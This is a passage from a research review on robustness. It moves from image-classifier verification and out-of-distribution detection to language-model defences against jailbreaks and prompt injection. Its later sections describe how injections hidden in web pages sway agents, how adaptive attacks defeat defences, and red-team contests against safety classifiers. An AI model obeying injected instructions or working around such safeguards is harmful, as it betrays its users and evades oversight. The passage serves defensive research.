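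Verifiers can sometimes handle a large network, because the difficulty also depends on the property they are checking. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights. In some of its 18 problems, the attacker can change only one pixel, which leaves far fewer possibilities to check than a change to all 150,528 pixel values. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. This is more realistic than altering every pixel separately, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

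### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main objection, which better verifiers would not resolve, is that a certificate shows how far an image is from one with a different label, but not whether its current label is correct. If an attacker alters a photograph of a panda until the model labels it "gibbon", the user may receive a certificate for the wrong label. Even a classifier that always gives the same label would get a certificate for every image.

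This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a certificate to decide whether to trust a particular image. Certified accuracy is still meaningful, because researchers measure it on images with known labels, so it gives the share of those images on which no attack within the budget can succeed. A user can rely on it only if the images in use resemble the test images and attackers stay within the budget. Cullen and colleagues point out that attackers can rotate an image or use a different norm, and that certificates could help attackers by showing them where not to search. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

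They also say that users have too little information to choose between methods. Papers rarely compare how much computation different kinds of certificate require. VNN-COMP compares verifiers fairly, but only those that use bound propagation and related methods, and it excludes randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks.

Cullen and colleagues argue that users who trust an incomplete guarantee too much may neglect other protections. This is their answer to the objection that even an incomplete guarantee improves security. They support it mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising, so it is better read as a warning than as a finding.

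The case for verification is stronger when a network is small and its designers can say in advance what it must do. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system in VNN-COMP, has 45 networks of 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and recommends a turn. A property can cover a range of situations, such as every case in which the other aircraft is far away, so checking it doesn't depend on an unknown label. The original verification took up to several days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

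Industry has shown some interest in this kind of use. The aerospace company Collins contributed a benchmark on predicting when aircraft parts will wear out, and explained that aviation authorities will want strong evidence before they approve such networks. In 2026 MathWorks added support for αβ-CROWN to MATLAB, and its *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to apply the verifier to the collision-avoidance networks.

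Even then, proving a property of a network does not prove that the aircraft will be safe. An ARCH-COMP benchmark for a related system, which tells pilots to climb or descend, simulates the aircraft's movements as well as the networks' advice. Sasaki and colleagues report results for four starting rates of descent. For the slowest, the tool CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft would stay apart even if the pilot always responded in the worst permitted way. For the other three, it found that such responses could bring the aircraft dangerously close.

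## Distribution shift and unfamiliar-image detection, 2023 to 2026

Attack budgets and certificates cover only small changes to an image. After 2022, researchers continued to study how classifiers handle new classes and new kinds of picture, and many of their findings concerned the tests they used. No detector of unfamiliar images was consistently the best, and several standard test sets for these detectors contained many familiar objects. CLIP's high accuracy on drawings and paintings depended heavily on the drawings and paintings in its training data.

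### A common test for detectors

By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, but researchers chose different test sets, and some tuned their detectors on the test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set up four standard benchmarks, with normal images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet or a 200-class part of ImageNet. Each benchmark divides its unfamiliar images into a "near" group that is hard to detect and a "far" group that is easier. Detectors may be tuned or trained on other unfamiliar images, but only from classes that don't appear in the test. The first version of OpenOOD allowed overlap, so some detectors only had to recognise classes they had already seen.

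None of the 40 methods in the benchmark was consistently best. The table gives AUROC, in percent, for five methods that work on an already trained classifier. Nearest neighbours measures how far an image's features lie from those of the closest training images. ASH sets most of the values in a late layer to zero before computing a score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
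|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (2016 baseline) | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH did best on ImageNet but was well below the 2016 baseline on CIFAR-10. It also did much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on unrelated images, reached 94.8% on the near group for CIFAR-10. It helped mainly when those training images resembled the unfamiliar images in the test.

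A detector for new classes should still accept a blurred photograph of a dog if "dog" is one of the known classes. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and the ImageNetV2 pictures to the normal images. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on the near group, and the baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The detectors were reacting to changes in style and quality as well as to new classes. A classifier that refuses to label any image that such a detector flags would lose much of the benefit of being made robust.

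### Known classes in the test sets

A test of this kind also assumes that the unfamiliar images contain no objects from the classes the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of a dozen test sets used with ImageNet classifiers. Objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. The share was below 5% in only two sets, OpenImage-O and a set of plant images.

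Some of the overlap came from the choice of classes. Places included hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases the picture also contained a known object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky. The test can therefore penalise a strong model for correctly recognising an ImageNet object. One vision transformer recognised some oranges behind a flying fox, and the test counted its confidence as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the same picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for detecting an unfamiliar image.

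The test sets contained enough known objects to hide real progress. A perfect detector set to accept 95% of normal images should also accept about 95% of the known objects in Species, which would give it an FPR95 of about 54% on that set instead of zero. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the known objects from four test sets, both detectors they compared did substantially better, and the gap between them changed.

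NINCO, a clean replacement whose creators inspected every image themselves, has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Many detectors could not consistently beat the 2016 baseline on it. ImageNet-OOD, another manually checked set, has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

OpenOOD v1.5 adopted NINCO as half of its near group for ImageNet, but the other half is SSB-hard. If 41.6% of the SSB-hard images actually show known classes, a perfect detector would score only about 79% on that set and 90% on the two sets together. The best score on the near group that Zhang and colleagues reported was 82.2%, from ASH on a network trained with more varied image alterations. The remaining room for improvement would then be about 8 points rather than 18.

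### Detection with class names

Vision-language models such as CLIP can detect unfamiliar images without training on the known classes. The detector reuses the similarities between an image and the class captions that CLIP computes to classify it. In the simplest method, the score is the highest probability after converting the similarities in the usual way:

S(x) = max over c of [ exp(s_c / τ) / sum over j of exp(s_j / τ) ]

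Here s_c is the similarity between the image and the caption for class c, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the score. In a made-up example, the captions are "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and τ is 0.01. A cat picture with similarities of 0.28 and 0.20 scores 99.97%. A fish picture with similarities of 0.18 and 0.17 scores 73%, so a threshold between the two scores would flag the fish. Adding a caption for fish would make fish a known class without retraining.

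Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with an ImageNet-trained vision transformer of the same size. CLIP was much better at detecting far images but showed no clear advantage on near ones. They thought it was too early to draw conclusions because most existing detectors did not work with CLIP. They also tested DINOv2, which was trained on a very large set of unlabeled images, after adding a final layer trained on ImageNet. It beat the ordinary ImageNet network in every comparison.

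For models trained on web images, "out of distribution" no longer has one clear meaning. CLIP's training images almost certainly include many fish, so a photograph of a fish falls outside a cat-and-dog task but is not unlike the model's training data. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines an image as out of distribution for a task if none of the known labels could be correct. This definition still works for a web-trained model, but whether an image qualifies then depends on the user's list of classes. If the term instead means "unlike the training data", few ordinary photographs would qualify, and researchers can't easily check which ones do.

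### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores and cleaner test sets cannot fix the main problem with these methods. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. If it learns to tell cats from dogs by features that an airplane happens to share with one of them, it can label the airplane with great confidence. Some detectors use class scores to measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, and others measure how far an image's features are from those seen in training, but neither measurement establishes whether the image comes from a different distribution.

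In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network had not learned to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two groups overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, little better than guessing.

Li and colleagues tested how much information ImageNet models' features contain for telling normal images from unfamiliar ones by training a linear classifier on the features of both. Real detectors don't see the unfamiliar images in advance, so the researchers treated this classifier's remaining errors as unavoidable. Even with features from a very large DINOv2 model, it fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Calling these errors unavoidable is too strong, however, because a linear classifier can miss differences that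 a nonlinear one would find.

They also found that features can contain useful information that is hard to pick out. Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful feature directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for detecting one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them required knowing in advance what kind of images to expect.

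Class scores can also mislead detectors, because many ImageNet photographs show several known objects, which makes a classifier unsure even though the images are normal. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was only about 60%. Across 14 models, detectors based on class scores failed to flag more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the usual threshold. Li and colleagues' result on the "striped" pictures from Textures is less convincing. The detectors did no better than chance on them, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that these pictures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

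Supporters of existing detectors can point to several remedies, and Li and colleagues tested the main ones:

- Outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.
- Ensembles treat disagreement between several trained models as a warning sign. With more training data the models agree more, so the signal gets weaker although unfamiliar images still exist.
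- An extra "anything else" class worked only for images similar to its training examples. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers could detect bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger models with more varied training did better, but a substantial gap remained between the best detector and the linear classifier.

Another option is to model the normal images and flag any image the model gives low probability. Li and colleagues show with a simple example why this can fail too. Suppose each input is a single number. Normal inputs come from a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives lower probability to larger numbers and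 reaches 92.1%, the best possible score. The best detector compares how likely an input is under the two distributions, and a model of the normal data gives only one of those likelihoods.

The strongest defence of current detectors is that they can be useful even though they test only indirectly whether an image is unfamiliar. ASH's 95.7% on far ImageNet images would be hard to explain otherwise, and Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Their criticism applies best to near images, where an unfamiliar class shares features with a known one and scores are much lower. They call for methods that estimate the probability that an image comes from another distribution, but don't offer one that works.

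Researchers have continued to develop detectors for existing classifiers. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) looks for better ways to use class scores, with test sets including NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) measures how far an image is from a version that the classifier would label differently. That version also helps to explain why the detector flagged the image. The definition of "out-of-distribution" is still in dispute. In November 2026, *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* discussed the complaint that many detectors confuse different kinds of shift, and called for jointly representing uncertainty about images and labels.

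### How much CLIP's training data resembled the tests

In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its varied training images, but they did not identify which kind of variety mattered. CLIP might simply have seen pictures much like the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for such pictures in LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch test images there, compared with near copies of 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a near copy in LAION-400M and 35% of those that had nothing similar in it.

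To test whether similar images caused the high scores, they first removed duplicates from LAION, which halved it, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image t, they then found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image x that was closer still:

remove x if s(t, x) > max over ImageNet images z of s(t, z)

The similarity s compares the features that a CLIP model computes for two images. After this pruning, the web collection was no closer to the test than ImageNet was. They trained new CLIP models on the full and pruned collections and compared their accuracy, in percent:

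| Training collection | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, about 201 million images | – | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned for ImageNet Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Pruned for six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

An ordinary ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would get only about 14% on ImageNet Sketch. CLIP's advantage was about 36 points, and pruning reduced it by only five or six points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar images were not the main cause of this advantage.

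A year later, a group including several of the same researchers challenged that conclusion. The pruning had removed sketches that resembled test images, such as a sketch of a dog, but left sketches of many other things. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions remained in the pruned collection, so a model trained on it could still have learned what sketches look like in general.

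This time the team removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of them to sort the remaining web images. With a strict threshold, the classifiers identified 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The table compares CLIP models trained on 57 million images each, using test sets from which the team had removed pictures in the wrong style.

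| Training images | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When renditions were removed from the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a similar loss with larger ones. Their models are much weaker than OpenAI's CLIP, which makes that extrapolation less certain. The strict filter also discarded most ambiguous images, but adding back only the renditions restored accuracy, so the missing renditions seem to have been the main cause of the loss.

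The two experiments together suggest that CLIP needs to train on plenty of pictures in the same style as a test picture, but not on a close match for it. Natural images helped a little with renditions. CLIP needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy when its training set also contained many natural images.

### A harder test for web-trained models

Blur, noise and JPEG damage are common on the web, so a good score on an older benchmark such as ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that should be rare even in web collections. They applied them at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, grouped into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat".

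They also tested 19 students in a darkened room. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to choose a class. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" scores below combine results from different people. EVA and EVA-02 are large vision transformers. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give about 6%.

| Distortion | EVA | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
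|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Bent vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Shifted strips and colours | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers cut from other pictures | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
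| Average | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. A few years earlier, people had been far better than the best models at recognising distorted images. Li, Klein and colleagues take the new scores as evidence of real progress on unexpected inputs, because the models had probably not been trained on these distortions.

However, the models' lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. EVA was trained partly by filling in hidden parts of images, which may have prepared it for covered objects. The strongest sticker setting hides about 92% of the object, so models may also use the background. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model had similar scores. But people and models tended to fail on different images, so similar scores don't mean they recognise objects in the same way.

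The general-purpose model in the table, GPT-4o, is several generations old, and current models may do much better. Even a perfect score would not guarantee good results with a new hospital scanner, because the distortions are deliberately artificial.

Most of this work came from universities and appeared at machine-learning conferences. Bitterwolf's study, Li and Lu's critique and LAION-C were all published at ICML. The US National Science Foundation supported OpenOOD and the critique. Germany's research ministry and Open Philanthropy, a US funder that also supported AI safety research, helped pay for LAION-C and the 2023 study of CLIP.

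### WILDS, DomainBed and adaptation during use

The success of web-trained models also drew attention away from older tests of generalisation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on generalising from one domain to another had mostly stopped. DomainBed, a 2020 comparison of methods for this problem, had found that specialised training barely beat plain training. Its seven datasets are still useful for testing. The 2024 study tested CLIP on one of them, DomainNet, after finding that four of its six parts each had at least 5% of their images in the wrong style.

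The newer studies use WILDS, the collection of shifts from real applications, less. Li and Lu's group cite it as an example of real shifts but run their image experiments mainly on ImageNet and CIFAR, and LAION-C also starts from ImageNet photographs. Tests built from ImageNet mostly show everyday objects, which web collections cover well. This leaves a gap in testing, because CLIP without fine-tuning had done poorly on the WILDS satellite and camera-trap tasks.

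Test-time adaptation aims to close such gaps after deployment by training the model further on the unlabelled images it receives. A common method adjusts a few of the network's parameters after each batch to make its predictions more confident. This works if most predictions are already right, but if many are wrong, the network reinforces its mistakes and may eventually give almost every image the same label. Small batches, or batches dominated by one class, make this more likely. Mixing images from different settings can also cause problems, which may be why self-learning had failed on some WILDS tasks. Confidence can keep rising while accuracy falls, so the model's confidence scores may not reveal the failure.

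## What language-model research took over

Language-model researchers borrowed adversarial training, randomized smoothing and detectors from work on images, along with the rule that a defence must be tested against attacks designed to defeat it. On images, these methods relied on a tight limit on the attacker's changes, a known correct label and a single task. A general-purpose chatbot usually has none of these. Adversarial training has still helped, especially against prompt injection, where researchers can define the correct answer. Certificates, which are formal guarantees of robustness, lost much of their value in text because they came to depend on assumptions about how attacks behave.

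### Adversarial training without pixels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. PGD improves an attack by changing the input in small steps, but no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the search for the worst change to a text a hard combinatorial problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker can add ten tokens to a prompt in 10⁵⁰ ways. According to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), even the fastest gradient-based searches take about a minute per example on a graphics card.

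Researchers got around this by attacking the numbers inside the model during training. In continuous adversarial training, the attacker adds a change δ to the embeddings x of a harmful request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, write the loss as

log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

The attacker picks δ to maximize this, and training then adjusts the weights to minimize it. A separate term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to what they were before.

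Latent adversarial training changes values in deeper layers instead. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) describes tests on models with up to seven billion weights. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses for comparison, the attacker takes 16 PGD steps and must keep the change within an L2 length of 6. This is Mądry's min-max formula with the attack moved from the pixels to the network's internal values. The limit is now hard to interpret, because people can't easily tell which prompts, if any, would cause an internal change of length 6, whereas they can look at a photograph altered by eight brightness levels. Hu and colleagues dropped the distance limit and restricted only the number of attack steps.

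The aim of training also changed, from keeping an image classifier's label the same under attack to keeping a chatbot from producing harmful content whatever the prompt. Hu and colleagues argue that existing methods protect the model against prompts similar to those in a small training set, but not against other natural ways of asking. They tested several defences for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on 100 harmful requests. All figures are percentages, and the last column comes from a test of whether models needlessly refuse harmless requests.

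| Training | Best of four standard attacks | Attack with generated prompts | Any of the five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 13 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| Latent adversarial training | 15 | 94 | 94 | 44 |
| Text and embedding attacks combined | 4 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

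Their own method, distributional adversarial training, adds varied prompts from a text diffusion model, then attacks the embeddings of those prompts as before. Raising the number of generated prompts per harmful request from one to 16 lowered the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%. Generated images had improved the robustness of image classifiers in the same way.

The drop from 88% to 36% probably somewhat overstates the gain in robustness, because the training prompts came from the same technique as the strongest attack tested. A new kind of attack could succeed more often. All the adversarially trained models also refused many more harmless requests, although their general knowledge scores hardly changed.

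It is not obvious why training against changes to embeddings should protect against typed attacks, since typed text may be unable to produce those changes. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes theory and experiments in which training against added text of one length protected against much longer additions, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length.

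### Prompt injection and the return of a correct answer

Prompt injection is closer to the image problem than jailbreaking is. If someone hides instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads, the correct response is the one the agent would have given without those instructions. Chen and colleagues based their training method, SecPO, on this fact.

An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained a model to prefer a good response y₁ over a response y₂ that follows the injection. To preserve the model's abilities, it also penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour on the same inputs. But the original model obeys injections, so this penalty worked against the defence. SecPO compares the new model with the original model's behaviour on the clean text instead:

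−log s( β log [ p(y₁ | injected) / p₀(y₁ | clean) ] − β log [ p(y₂ | injected) / p₀(y₂ | clean) ] )

Here p is the model being trained, p₀ is the original model, β controls how closely the two must match, and s maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For each training example, SecPO pushes the weights in the same direction as the older loss, but harder when the injection had swayed the original model. TRADES had similarly trained an image classifier to keep its output under attack close to its output on the clean image.

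Chen and colleagues combined this loss with adversarial training. Other language models searched for injections that worked against the model as it trained, making 240 attempts per training example. Training a model with eight billion weights took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics cards. Chen and colleagues then reused these injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, in seven hours on eight cards. The first three rows below give the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B.

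| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Strongest of three adaptive attacks | 100 | 94.0 | 13.3 |
| Adaptive attack on agent tasks, up to 800 attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| Average score on six ordinary tests (%) | 88.9 | 88.4 | 89.1 |

Meta-SecAlign looked almost perfect against fixed attacks but failed against nearly every adaptive one, much like the image defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018. SecPO did far better without lowering scores on ordinary tests, whereas robust image classifiers still lose accuracy on clean images. It did not solve the problem, because the attack still succeeded on seven of the 80 agent tasks, and someone who posts malicious text online can try as often as they like. The evaluation was also limited, since Chen and colleagues ran the attacks themselves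 and assumed that the agent knows which text to distrust and, in the main tests, that attackers lack the model's weights.

### Who gains from more computation

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (ICML 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied whether larger models and more computation favour attackers or defenders. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, led the study. Most experiments turned language models into classifiers that decide, for example, whether an email is spam. Each text then had a fixed correct label, as in image classification, so a program could tell whether an attack had worked. The classifiers came from two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). The attacks added a short string to the text.

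A language model's size alone did not reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Running an attack for longer steadily raised its success rate, so attackers benefited more reliably from extra computation than defenders did from larger models.

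Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained it on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness.

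They then measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For a model of a given size, the relation was roughly

attack computation ∝ (defence computation)^b, with b below 1

If b were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only 1.4 times as much computation to match a defender who doubled the amount of adversarial training. An attacker who also doubled their computation would therefore succeed more often. Attackers had this advantage at every model size in the study. But attacks on larger models needed a greater share of the computation originally used to train the model, and Howe and colleagues concluded that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues.

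That long-run conclusion is an extrapolation, mostly from simple classifiers. The comparison also leaves out an advantage for defenders, who spend compute on adversarial training once, while the attacker in this study had to spend it again for each text. A single string that worked on many texts would reduce that advantage.

Defenders also rarely know which attack they will face. Models trained against a strong attack resisted a weaker one, and the larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker put the adversarial string near the end of the text rather than at the very end. When the string came at the beginning, no model reliably kept its robustness. Similarly, an image classifier that adversarial training had made robust to one kind of change could fail completely under another.

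### Smoothing and certificates for text

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to pixel values, which has no direct equivalent for tokens, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, replaced the noise with random typing errors. They had noticed that one common type of jailbreak, which adds an odd-looking string to a request, often stops working if a few of its characters change. Their defence works as follows:

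1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a set share of the characters in each.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Judge whether each response is harmful, and take a majority vote.
4. Return one of the responses that agree with the vote.

The method needs no retraining, but it multiplies the computation for each answer by the number of copies. Changing characters also makes ordinary questions harder to understand. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) cites the resulting loss of performance as a reason to use transformations that preserve meaning.

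SmoothLLM comes with a certificate, which assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed. For example, an attacker might add 100 characters to make a prompt of 240. If the defence changes 10% of the prompt, it changes 24 characters in each copy. If k is 8, enough of those changes fall in the attacker's string to stop the attack in 86% of copies, and a vote across ten copies blocks it 99.9% of the time.

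Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and found that it rarely holds. As more characters changed, the attacks' success rate fell gradually and did not reach zero. In one experiment, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043

which gives 9.7% after ten changes and never falls below 4.3%. They proposed a weaker assumption, that an attack still works with probability at most ε after k changes. With ε at 5%, the vote in the example would still block the attack about 99.6% of the time.

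The weaker assumption is more realistic, but defenders have to estimate ε from known attacks. The analysis also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Cohen's certificate for images needs no such assumptions, because it covers every change within the radius. The text version usefully estimates how well the defence handles familiar attacks, but its guarantee would not cover a new attack that survives typing errors.

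### From unusual inputs to harmful content

A perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, is the closest text equivalent of a detector of unfamiliar images. It can catch gibberish, but Howe and colleagues found that one of their attacks got past such a filter on a random sample of texts. The generated prompts in Hu's tests also resembled natural language. Harmful requests can be ordinary sentences, and many unusual sentences are harmless, so improbability is a poor guide to whether a request is harmful.

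Deployed safeguards look for harmful content directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system in which one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the output as the model generates it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. Participants in a public contest to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many forbidden questions.

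*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses less compute and is harder to break. A classifier now judges each response together with the conversation that led to it. Simple classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to ones that need more compute, and some of the checks read the language model's internal activations. The system refused one in 2,000 requests in real traffic, whereas researchers usually test image detectors at a setting that rejects one normal image in 20. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that made the system answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

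This is the strongest evidence that defenders can make progress. An attacker has to fool the language model and the classifiers at once, and the output must still contain something useful, which limits how far the attacker can disguise it. Attackers on images did not have this difficulty because they needed only a wrong label. But the company tested its own system, and an attack that worked on seven of the eight questions would not have counted as a complete success. The result also provides little evidence about how the system would perform against an attacker who has the weights of the model and its classifiers. Many image detectors failed against attackers with that kind of access.

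Abstaining from doubtful answers is harder to carry over to language models. An image classifier can decline to answer when its top probability is too low, provided its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A language model has no fixed list of answers and spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer. If it gives "Paris" 45%, "It's Paris" 40% and "Lyon" 15%, a 50% threshold would make it abstain even though it puts 85% on Paris. A threshold makes sense only after the wordings are grouped by meaning, which is difficult for long answers. Refusals in safety training look similar to abstention, but they depend on whether an answer would be harmful, not whether it would be wrong.

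### Why progress is harder to measure

The rule about adaptive attacks still applies in principle to language models, but it is harder to follow. On images, automatic attacks that use gradients find worse cases than people do. On language models, Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found stronger jailbreaks than automatic methods did in 2025. A defender of a language model therefore can't rely on a standard program, such as AutoAttack for images, as a reasonable minimum test. The table draws on the argument by Rando and colleagues and on the work of Hu, Chen and their colleagues.

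| | Small changes to images | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Keep the original label | Never produce harmful content | Respond as if the injection were absent |
| Limit on the attacker | A fixed distance from the original | Usually none | Can write anything, but only in untrusted text |
| Test of success | Compare two labels | A person or language model judges the answer | Often a program checks for a forbidden action |

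Research on image classifiers limits how far an attacker can change an image, because a large enough change could turn a cat into a dog, and the label should then change too. A language model should not give harmful instructions whatever the prompt, so there is no obvious equivalent limit on changes to prompts. Some researchers even study attackers who can retrain the model, which would be a trivial way to break an image classifier.

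Rando and colleagues also criticise the use of language models as judges. A defence that filters its outputs with the same judge that later scores it gets a perfect score by definition. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that such judges do not measure robustness reliably. But judges can work well when the question is specific. One prompt-injection benchmark counted an attack as successful if the response contained a certain word, even inside another word, so "indicate" counted as "cat". Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 responses by hand and found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 as successes. Requiring nine verdicts from three language models to agree produced no errors on the same responses.

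Companies also change commercial models without notice. When an attack stops working, outside researchers can't tell whether the model has become more robust in general or the company has only blocked that particular prompt.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, since an image classifier must sometimes answer "guacamole" but a language model never needs to explain how to build a bomb. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define what the model must never say. They also accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but say that worst-case security had barely improved. They originally warned that another decade of work "may fail" to produce meaningful progress, and in the version published at ICML in 2026 they wrote that it "may be failing".

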